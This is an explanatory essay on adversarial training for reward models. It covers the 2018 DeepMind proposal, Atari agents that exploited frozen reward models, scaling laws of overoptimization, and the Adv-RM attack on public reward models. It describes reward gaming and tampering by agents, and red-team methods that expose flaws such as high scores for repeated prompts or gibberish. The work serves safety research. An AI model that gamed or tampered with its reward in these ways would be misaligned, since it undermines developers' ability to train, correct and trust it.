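# Training agents to find weaknesses in a reward model and the smallest input change that causes an unacceptable outcome

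## The 2018 proposal and what it asks for

Reward modelling is a way of training an AI system on a task that has no automatic score, such as answering email or running a business, where only the person who wants the work done can tell good work from bad. People give feedback on examples of behaviour, a neural network learns from the feedback to predict what they would approve of, and a second system then trains on the network's predictions. If the network overrates some kind of bad behaviour, training pushes the second system towards it.

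*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) laid out a research programme around reward modeling at the AI laboratory DeepMind. One of the ten approaches it lists for dealing with the method's difficulties is to train agents to find failures, then show what they find to a person and add it to the training data. The proposal is only a few sentences long and leaves open most of what someone would need to know to carry it out, such as how to recognise a failure, what makes one change to an input smaller than another, and when to stop looking.

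### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose its actions, so that it collects more reward. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and for a language model the action is the text it writes.

A *reward model* is a network that supplies the numerical reward when the environment does not. People are poor at assigning rewards directly. Leike and colleagues note that the rewards people give often depend on what the agent is currently doing, so the same behaviour can earn different rewards at different times. One way around this is to show a person two clips of an agent at work, or two answers to the same question, and ask which is better. Paul Christiano, Leike and others had trained agents from such choices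 in 2017, and the DeepMind programme builds on that work.

To turn choices into scores, researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. Write $x$ for the situation (a question, say), $y_w$ for the behaviour that the person preferred, $y_l$ for the one they rejected, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ for the reward model's score, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The model assumes that the chance of the person preferring $y_w$ depends on the difference between the scores:

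$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then looks for the $\phi$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the network scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, it gives the person's choice a probability of 0.88, and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the preferred answer two points lower, the pair adds 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. A score of 5 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores, and anyone who claims that a reward model scores an answer too high has to specify what they are comparing it with.

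Once the reward model exists, the policy $\pi_\theta$ trains to score well on it. For language models, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_0$, the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

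KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on text that the starting model would rarely write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model.

Developers accept that drawback because reward models go wrong on strange inputs. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, pointed out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that reward models for language would still give high scores to gibberish, even when researchers kept retraining them as the policy changed. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't fix the reward model. The policy that maximises the objective exactly is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta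 = 0.1$, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its probability, relative to an equally good answer with a correct score, by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the starting model wrote the overrated answer once in ten thousand tries, and all other answers were equally good and correctly scored, the fully trained policy would write it about 69% of the time.

### What can go wrong

Leike and colleagues list five challenges for reward modelling. Two concern feedback: how much people can provide, and whether it covers the situations the agent will meet. The other three are reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes and the reward-result gap. Adversarial training is relevant to all three, and they mention adversarial inputs in discussing each.

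*Reward hacking* means getting more reward than the user intended by exploiting a flaw in the process that determines the reward. In reward *gaming*, the agent finds bad behaviour that the reward function scores highly. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. In reward *tampering*, the agent interferes with the feedback, the observation given to the reward model, the code that runs the model, or the memory that holds the result. For instance, Super Mario World allows a player to execute arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score.

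The 2018 proposal is limited because gaming and tampering need different remedies. A better reward model would in principle end gaming. Leike and colleagues say that whether it can do so in practice is arguably one of the biggest open questions about the method and possibly its greatest weakness. Tampering bypasses the reward model, so more labelled examples may do nothing against it, and the developer has to secure the software, the hardware and the feedback channel. To discover tampering, an attacker would have to act inside the environment where the reward computation runs, because submitting text to a reward model and reading the score will never reveal it.

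Strange behaviour doesn't prove that an agent is hacking its reward model either. In its match against a human champion, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A search that reports every strange, high-scoring behaviour would also report that move.

An *unacceptable outcome* is one so bad that the agent must never cause it. For example, a personal assistant should never write certain emails, and a cooking robot must not use poisonous ingredients. Ordinary training handles such cases badly because an agent normally learns that something is bad by doing it. Ordinary testing can also miss rare failures. One that occurs once in 100,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000. Even an agent that avoids the outcome under normal conditions may cause it by accident when something in its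 input changes. The proposal calls the smallest such change a "minimal perturbation".

Leike and colleagues define the *reward-result gap* as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent seems to be maximising. Inverse reinforcement learning infers that function from the agent's behaviour. Because of this gap, an agent can misbehave even when the reward model is right. The gap can open when rewards are too rare to learn from, the agent explores too little, training stalls, or someone feeds the agent inputs designed to mislead it.

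### The proposal

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a neural network gets it wrong. The classic case is a photograph with a change too faint for a person to notice, which a classifier then assigns to the wrong category. *Adversarial training* means training the network on such inputs. In its standard form for images, with $f_\theta$ for the classifier, $c$ for the correct label, $\ell$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the alteration, the developer solves

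$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,c\big)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, an inner search finds the most damaging input change no larger than $\varepsilon$, and an outer loop adjusts the network to withstand it. In 2018, Leike and colleagues wrote that this was empirically the most effective strategy so far against adversarial inputs.

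The 2018 proposal sought to go beyond small perturbations because nobody had a rigorous and general definition of an adversarial perturbation. Small perturbations work for photographs because a tiny change in pixel values doesn't change the correct label. In an instruction, though, removing the single word "not" can reverse the correct behaviour. Real attackers also aren't limited to tiny changes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* lists rotated images, patches added to a scene, and unaltered pictures that an attacker picks from a real dataset because the classifier gets them wrong.

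So Leike and colleagues suggested replacing the formula with agents. These agents would look for flaws in the reward model, ways a policy could hack it, and "the minimal perturbation that leads to an unacceptable outcome". The researchers compared them to red teams, groups that look for attack strategies a real adversary might use, such as exploiting holes in computer security. The user would then review the failures the agents found and add them to the reward model's training feedback.

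The advantage over ordinary feedback is that an attacker could show people a loophole before the agent uses it. If people only judge what the agent has already done, they learn about the loophole afterward.

The paper itself raises the objection that, even if the method works, the extra data might take too much human work to collect, because every failure needs a person's attention. This is a serious limit for a scheme meant to use as little human feedback as possible.

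For the sentence that contains the idea, the paper cites only *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, which was at the time an anonymous conference submission on uncovering catastrophic failures in trained agents. The paper cites the same manuscript again when discussing how to test an agent before people trust it. Because the manuscript deals with agents, the paper had no worked example for the half of the proposal that concerns reward models.

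The word "adversarial" has kept the wider meaning since. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) defines adversarial training as using an adversary to generate training examples in order to improve worst-case performance, and the definition doesn't mention small changes. The adversaries included people who used a software tool to help them find failures in a text filter.

### Forerunners

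Amodei and colleagues had already described the idea in 2016. They observed that a learning system is in an adversarial relationship with its reward function, and that the system may be powerful while the reward function is static. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, so that it could explore the environment for scenarios that the trained system rated high and a human labelled low. This checking agent would have to be more powerful, in what they called a somewhat subtle sense, than the agent it checks. The same condition applies to the 2018 proposal, because a policy that searches better than the checking agent will find the loopholes first.

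Christiano, a co-author of that paper, described a more specific scheme for catastrophes in the same year. An agent and an adversary play a game in which the adversary acts as the environment. The adversary chooses what the agent observes, the agent responds, and a judge decides whether the transcript of their exchange is catastrophic. If it is, the transcript is added to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and to the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the games begin again. Once the adversary has failed in a fixed number of games in a row, the agent may act in the real world for one episode.

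A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that one could fairly expect the agent to cope with them. Without the plausibility condition, the adversary could win by giving the agent nonsensical observations.

### Two searches

The two halves of the 2018 sentence describe different problems, with different targets. They are easier to compare in symbols.

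The *reward-model search* looks for behaviour that the reward model rates high and that deserves a low rating. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, the score that behaviour deserves by the user's intentions, and let $y_0$ be an ordinary response to the same situation, which serves as the point of comparison. The attacker has to

$$\text{find } (x,y) \text{ such that}\quad r_\phi(x,y) > r_\phi(x,y_0) \quad\text{and}\quad r^*(x,y) < r^*(x,y_0)$$

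In the *perturbation search* the target is the trained policy. Let $U$ be the set of unacceptable outcomes, $d$ a measure of distance between inputs, and $x$ an input on which the policy behaves acceptably. The attacker looks for

$$x'_{\min} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big[\pi_\theta \text{ produces an outcome in } U \text{ from } x'\big] \ge \tau$$

The proposal includes the threshold $\tau$ because policies and environments are often partly random. The attacker looks for the smallest change that causes a given error, whereas image researchers usually fix the size of the change and look for the worst error within that limit.

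The reward-model search tests only the reward model and the perturbation search tests only the policy, so success in one guarantees nothing about the other. A reward model can contain flaws that the current policy has never encountered. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent cannot necessarily give the reward model arbitrary inputs, since it has to produce them by acting in the environment. An attacker without that restriction may therefore report weaknesses that no policy could reach. Conversely, a robot may crash after a slight change in lighting even though its reward model scores crashes correctly.

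The only repair mentioned in the 2018 passage is adding the failure to the feedback dataset, which corrects the reward model. If the reward model already gave the crash a low score, the new label changes it little, and the developer has to train the policy on the altered situation instead.

Both searches need a judge. The attacker needs some access to $r^*$ in the reward-model search, and needs to know whether an outcome belongs to $U$ in the perturbation search. Usually a computer can evaluate neither $r^*$ nor membership in $U$, since the lack of a usable true reward is why people train reward models. Experimenters therefore use a *gold reward*, a stand-in such as a stronger reward model or a panel of human judges. The proposal relies on the user, who is slow and can be wrong. Christiano thought that for powerful systems the judge would have to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent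 than the system being trained, and Leike and colleagues wanted agents trained on simpler tasks to help the user evaluate harder ones. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* objects that these helpers are also neural networks and can be exploited. An attacker rewarded for every failure the judge confirms will likewise learn to produce cases that the judge mistakes for failures.

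Only the perturbation search needs a distance measure, and it is undefined without one. Almost any policy will fail if its input changes enough. A driving agent fails if someone paints over its camera, but that reveals little, whereas a failure after a slight change shows how thin the margin of safety is. Whether a change counts as slight depends on the measure. Amodei and colleagues had met the same difficulty when they considered penalising a robot for changing its surroundings, because the choice of representation and distance can decide whether a room with a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing.

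Christiano's plausibility condition also excludes trivial failures, but it can give a different result from a limit on the size of the change. Heavy rain is plausible even though it alters every pixel of a camera image, while a carefully tuned pattern of faint noise is a tiny change that weather would never produce. Which condition matters more depends on whether the developer is worried about chance failures or deliberate attacks, and Christiano does not specify this in the 2018 passage.

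Neither search has a built-in stopping rule. A single confirmed case proves that a failure exists, but if the attacker finds none, the target may be sound or the attacker may be weak. Similarly, the smallest perturbation found so far is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Christiano's game stops after a set number of failed attempts, but the developer chooses that number, and reaching it doesn't guarantee that no failures remain. Searching every possible environment would guarantee this, but the computation required grows exponentially.

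When the target has trained on the attacker's findings, a falling success rate doesn't show that the target is robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a 2017 result in which networks trained against small perturbations resisted the usual attacks in a tiny region around each input, but adversarial examples made for a different network still fooled them. Christiano illustrated the general worry by supposing that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. Each new failure would then take about as much computing as all the earlier ones together, and the world, which is far more complex than any training procedure, would still produce failures that the attacker never reached.

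## Atari agents that exploited a fixed reward model

The paper that made the 2018 proposal includes an example of agents exploiting a reward model without being trained to look for flaws. The example comes from an experiment published the same month in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), in which agents learned nine Atari games without access to the score. Video games suit such an experiment because each keeps its own score, which the researchers used as the true reward when they evaluated the results. They blacked out the score display during the experiment so that no network could read it.

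### Training the reward model from short clips

The agent began by imitating recordings of an expert player. It then played on its own, and an annotator compared pairs of 25-step clips (about 1.7 seconds each) from its games. The annotator could prefer one clip, call them equal, or call them incomparable, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. In most runs the annotator was a program that judged clips by the game's score, and in others it was a contractor with no experience of reinforcement learning.

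The reward model was a small neural network that took four successive game frames as input and output one number. To compare two clips, the researchers summed its outputs over each clip and used the totals in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of single scores.

Each label applies to a whole clip, so it doesn't show which of the 25 moments earned the points. It also doesn't show how many points separate two clips, so the label is the same whether a 10-point clip loses to one worth 11 points or one worth 100.

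Training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. The reward model stayed fixed within a round. At the end of each round, the annotator compared pairs of clips picked at random from the latest play, and the reward model trained further on all the labels so far. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, including 500 collected before the first round. The labelling rate fell from roughly 50 pairs a round at the start to about 5 at the end. The labelled clips covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, so the reward model was extrapolating for more than 99% of the steps.

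### What happened when the reward model stopped learning

To test the finished reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from the best run in each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than an agent whose reward model had kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. For comparison, agents with continuing feedback averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. The paper plots the collapse for one run per game and doesn't tabulate it, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

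The paper shows the agents' play in videos, but its text gives only timing as a general cause. The learned reward closely matched the game score over 1,000 steps but matched it less closely over 25, and an agent can exploit rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a reward model gave reward a few frames before the character picked up a treasure, an agent that repeatedly approached the treasure, stopped short and stepped back would collect the reward each time without scoring.

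Continuing feedback tends to correct such a trick. Once the agent uses the trick often, it appears in the clips, the annotator marks it down and the reward model learns the correction. Whenever the agent in this experiment learned from stored experience, it also recomputed the rewards with the current reward model, so past successes with the trick lost their value too. Ibarz and colleagues compared this process of exploitation and correction to adversarial training. They still saw the game score dip at times while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

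There are two reasons to be careful with that result. The first is that random clips reveal only common behaviour. A trick that takes up half of the agent's play is almost certain to appear among the ten clips of a late round. But a trick that shows up in one clip in 100,000 would probably not appear in any of the experiment's 13,600 clips, and an ordinary test would probably miss it too.

The annotator was also usually a program with access to the true reward, rather than a person. Agents trained on human feedback did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the human annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. More labels of the same kind would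 not have corrected these problems, and a user who reviews an attacker's findings could make similar mistakes.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) later reproduced the basic problem outside Atari, in small tabular environments and in continuous control. Some learned rewards could not train a new agent from scratch, and how badly they failed could depend on the reward model's design and the mix of behaviour in its training data. Researchers had mostly evaluated the agent that trained alongside the reward model, which can hide the failure. McKinney and colleagues recommend routinely training new agents on the learned reward to check for it.

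### The ordinary agent as an attacker

The new Atari agents were trained to maximise the predicted reward and were not told to look for flaws, but in three games exploiting a flaw in the reward model was the best way to maximise it. An ordinary agent therefore already acts as an attacker. It is a good one in one respect, because every exploit it finds is behaviour that a policy can carry out in the environment.

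An agent trained only to maximize a fixed reward model can find flaws in it, but is otherwise a poor attacker. It gains nothing from a low true reward, so it ignores any flaw that earns less reward from the model than playing as intended. Once it finds a flaw that earns more, it tends to keep exploiting it. The Atari agents took random actions 10% of the time at first and only 1% after the first 100,000 steps, which left them little chance of finding a second flaw. The agent also doesn't report the flaws it finds. Ibarz and colleagues could tell exploitation from success because they had the game score, but a developer training an agent to answer email would see only a rising reward curve. Later researchers deliberately trained attackers by rewarding them for exposing flaws.

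### Measuring the damage in language models

A developer can't work out from three failures in nine games how much training against a reward model is safe. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They use "overoptimization" to mean training against a reward model past the point where the true reward starts to fall.

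Measuring it with human judges would have taken a huge number of labels, so the researchers replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's score. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

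They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For both, they used the KL divergence to measure how far the result had moved from the starting policy.

For best-of-n a short calculation gives the divergence exactly. Rank all possible answers from 0 to 1 by the reward model's score, ignoring ties. A single random answer has a uniformly distributed rank $u$, and the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, so

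$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$, which governs the early gain, and $\beta$, which governs the later loss, differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it predicted the results well. The second curve can't be right close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

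Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d^* = 2$, a divergence of 4, which means picking the best of about 147 answers. The gold reward there is 0.80. At $n = 60{,}000$ it has fallen to 0.53, even though the chosen answers have higher reward-model scores than at any smaller $n$. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d^*$.

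Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was slower. More labels also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same divergence, though only two policy sizes were compared. The KL penalty, which developers use to keep a policy near its starting point, acted only like early stopping. At a given divergence, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although this may depend on the training settings.

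Part of the shortfall arises because choosing high-scoring answers favors those the reward model overrates by chance. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, answers that scored 2 would have an average gold score of 1. Such noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than predicted but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" fails.

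They also worked out what repeated feedback should achieve. Suppose that the developer trains a fresh reward model $k$ times along the way, that the constants stay the same, and that the distances add up. Each stage then covers $d/k$, and the final gold reward is

$$k\,R_{\text{RL}}(d/k) = R_{\text{RL}}(d) + \beta\,d\log k$$

This predicts the size of the benefit from continuing feedback in the Atari experiment. Gao and colleagues did not test the assumptions, and the formula must fail for large $k$ because it grows without limit.

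A riddle from the paper's data, which asks what is full of holes but still holds water, shows how far a gold reward can be trusted. When the small reward model chose the best of 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Its best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored that at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures only the gap between the two reward models, not the further gap between the larger one and what people want. The paper adds that its policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

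### What later studies changed

The rise and fall also appears in methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from these methods, using the language model GPT-4 as judge in place of a gold reward. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n curve. The results therefore support the rise and fall more than the particular formula.

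*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) brought the amount of feedback into the law. With a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, performance grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. The fits explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Under this formula performance levels off where the 2022 curves turn downwards, and past that point only more data helps, very slowly. If the formula held exactly, going from 90,000 comparisons to 9 million would raise the ceiling by about 18%. The 2018 proposal is in effect a bet that comparisons chosen by an attacker are worth more than that apiece.

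### Why a low test error is not enough

The frozen reward models for Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye all failed when a new agent was trained on them, although they had looked sound. In Hero, the learned reward matched the score well over long stretches of play. In the other two games, the training loss came fairly close to its lowest possible value, partly because most pairs of clips contained no points and gave the network little to learn from.

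Some algebra explains how this can happen. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the test answers come, and let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on it, with both rewards on the same scale. If the trained policy $\pi$ writes only answers that $D$ can also produce, its own average error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|r_\phi - r^*| = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}\,|r_\phi - r^*|\Big] \;\le\; \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}\cdot\varepsilon$$

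The test error is multiplied by the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the test distribution $D$. For best-of-n, this ratio can reach $n$, the largest value of the density $n u^{n-1}$. For a policy that maximises the reward model without restraint, it can reach one divided by the answer's probability under $D$. If the answer never occurs under $D$, there is no bound.

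Suppose one answer in 20,000 is worthless and the reward model overrates it by 10 points, enough to beat every other answer. This adds 0.0005 to the average error, and a test set of 10,000 comparisons would contain about one such answer. But if we sampled 60,000 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, it would be one of these worthless answers 95% of the time. A policy free to maximise the reward would write only such answers.

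*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a case of the unbounded kind. A network learned the reward in a simple grid world from an expert's moves, and its predictions were close to the true rewards on similar moves. However, it had apparently learned a different rule that happened to match the true one on those moves. In a modified grid world with an object that destroys the goal, an agent following the learned reward would go to that object and receive a true return of zero.

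Test error is still somewhat informative, since Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss are about equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. This finding concerns averages over many questions within one family of models, so it doesn't rule out a rare answer with a very wrong score. In the example above, someone who draws answers at random needs about 20,000 of them to see one overrated answer and then has to recognise it, whereas an attacker can sort the same answers by the reward model's score and find it at the top.

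## An attacker trained against language reward models: Adv-RM

The answers that a reward model scores highest can include overrated ones as well as good ones, and the 2018 proposal relies on the user to tell them apart. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model instead. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores high and the second scores low. It then adds these responses to the target's training data as examples of bad answers. Most of the researchers work at the chip maker NVIDIA, which also built two of the reward models they attacked.

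People do not label the individual failures because of the cost. Bukharin and colleagues note that Amodei and colleagues described adversarial training for reward models in 2016 but did not implement it, and that using human annotators as the 2016 paper suggested would be expensive.

### The attacker's reward

The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It writes four responses to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that receive a higher reward than the others. The target's score is $r_1$ and the second reward model's score is $r_2$, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

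The simplest scheme would pay the attacker for any large gap between the two scores, provided the target's score is high. But two reward models can both score a response far above average and still differ a lot, and such a response is probably good. So the researchers gave the second score a larger weight, $\lambda$, which makes a low $r_2$ count for more than a high $r_1$:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

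The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the language model's responses to the same prompt before reinforcement learning. The researchers tried weights of 8, 10 and 12.

Suppose that $\lambda = 10$, $T(x) = 0.2$ and failing the threshold costs 25 points. Three invented responses to a question about exercise would then earn the following:

| Response | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Attacker's reward |
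|---|---|---|---|
| A sound, specific answer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 − 9.0 = −8.0 |
| The question copied out four times | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0.8 + 20.0 = 20.8 |
| A one-word insult | −1.5 | −2.4 | −1.5 − 25.0 = −26.5 |

The formula subtracts $C$, but the paper's appendix sets $C = -25$. Taken literally, this would turn the penalty into a bonus, and the insult would receive 23.5, more than the copied question. The paper describes $C$ as a constant that gives every response below the threshold a lower reward than every response above it, so the intended value must be a penalty of 25 points. Even this penalty doesn't guarantee that ordering, because an outstanding answer with $r_1 = 1.0$ and $r_2 = 3.0$ would receive −29, less than the insult, though such scores are rare.

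Without the threshold, the insult would earn $-1.5 + 24 = 22.5$, the most of the three, and the attacker would learn to write text to which both reward models already give low scores. When the researchers removed the threshold, the attack success rate fell from 93% to zero.

The paper loosely calls $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ a measure of uncertainty. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary responses and $\lambda = 10$, this quantity has a correlation of −0.998 with $r_2$. In practice, the attacker searches for the response that the second reward model scores lowest among those that the target scores above average.

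After training, a filter keeps a response only if the target scores it above the threshold and $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. With the same assumed correlation, one standard deviation is 9.2 points, so the cutoff is about 18 and the copied question passes.

### A test with a known gold reward

To check whether these responses are bad, the researchers first ran the kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues introduced. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and relabelled a public set of human comparisons with it. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, one as the target and the other as the second reward model. The two differed only in the random seed that set the order of the training data.

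The paper measures success in two ways. An attack meets the standard criterion if the target and the gold reward rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, which is the definition of the reward-model search. Two nearly equal responses can meet this criterion by chance, so the strict criterion requires the target to score the attack above its average for ordinary responses and the gold reward to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below the gold reward's average for them. The paper equates this cutoff with the bottom 5% of ordinary responses, although for a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%.

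On 128 prompts from the training data, 99% of attacks met the standard criterion and 93% met the strict one. On 128 test prompts, all attacks met both, though a true failure rate of up to about 2% would still be plausible.

All the other attacks succeeded far less often than Adv-RM. Swapping words for synonyms had a 19% success rate on test prompts by the standard criterion and never met the strict one. That attack had 50 or 100 tries per prompt (the paper gives both numbers), while Adv-RM had four. Rewriting responses in another style, such as Shakespearean English, never worked.

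For the most informative comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary policy against the target for three times as long as was useful. It met the strict criterion on only 1% to 3% of prompts. Its responses were often good, with quirks such as too much formatting. Its training, like that of the Atari agents, did not favor exploiting flaws over doing good work.

In two more ablations, removing the final filter reduced strict success on training prompts from 93% to 73%, and weighting the two reward models equally reduced it to 16%. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from training it to get a very low score from the second model.

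### Three public reward models

The researchers then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public test of how well such models pick the better of two answers. No gold reward exists for these models, so people and two language models judged the results. Four annotators compared about 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B each judged 128 pairs in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same in both.

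| Target | Flaw found | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Only five of the nine results reach the success rates above 80% claimed in the paper's introduction. By the human judgments, the attack still beat the synonym swaps and the overtrained policy by a wide margin on all three targets, with neither of those exceeding 24%.

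The 24% is far below the 83% of attacks on the same target that people confirmed. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool the judging models too. This is plausible here because the judge and the target both come from the Llama family, but one low figure can't establish it. The judges also disagreed about the synonym swaps. On the Skywork target, DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of them as successes, people 20% and Llama 405B 2%. The measured success rate of attacks on a real reward model therefore depends heavily on who judges them.

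The flaws are mostly specific to one reward model. Attacks that worked on one NVIDIA model did not work on the other, and the researchers saw only weak transfer involving the Skywork model. A developer therefore has to run the attack again for each new reward model.

### Retraining the target

To repair a target reward model, the researchers paired each adversarial response with an ordinary response to the same prompt and marked the ordinary one as preferred. They chose the ordinary responses from those the target scored above its average. The target had ranked every such pair the wrong way round, so each pair adds at least 0.69 to the Bradley-Terry loss and gives training much more to correct than a pair the target gets right by two points, which adds 0.13.

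They added about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and then trained a new attacker against it. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded. This failure shows only that this attacker could no longer find weaknesses in the reward model.

They retrained 8-billion-parameter reward models rather than the three public models, both in the gold-reward setting and on real human comparisons, and then trained policies against them. With human comparisons, a policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on a conventional reward model. In the gold-reward setting, a policy's peak score rose only slightly, and the benefit was mainly that the score no longer collapsed afterwards.

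Accuracy on RewardBench, the standard test, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so the test would hardly have revealed the repair, just as it had not revealed the flaws.

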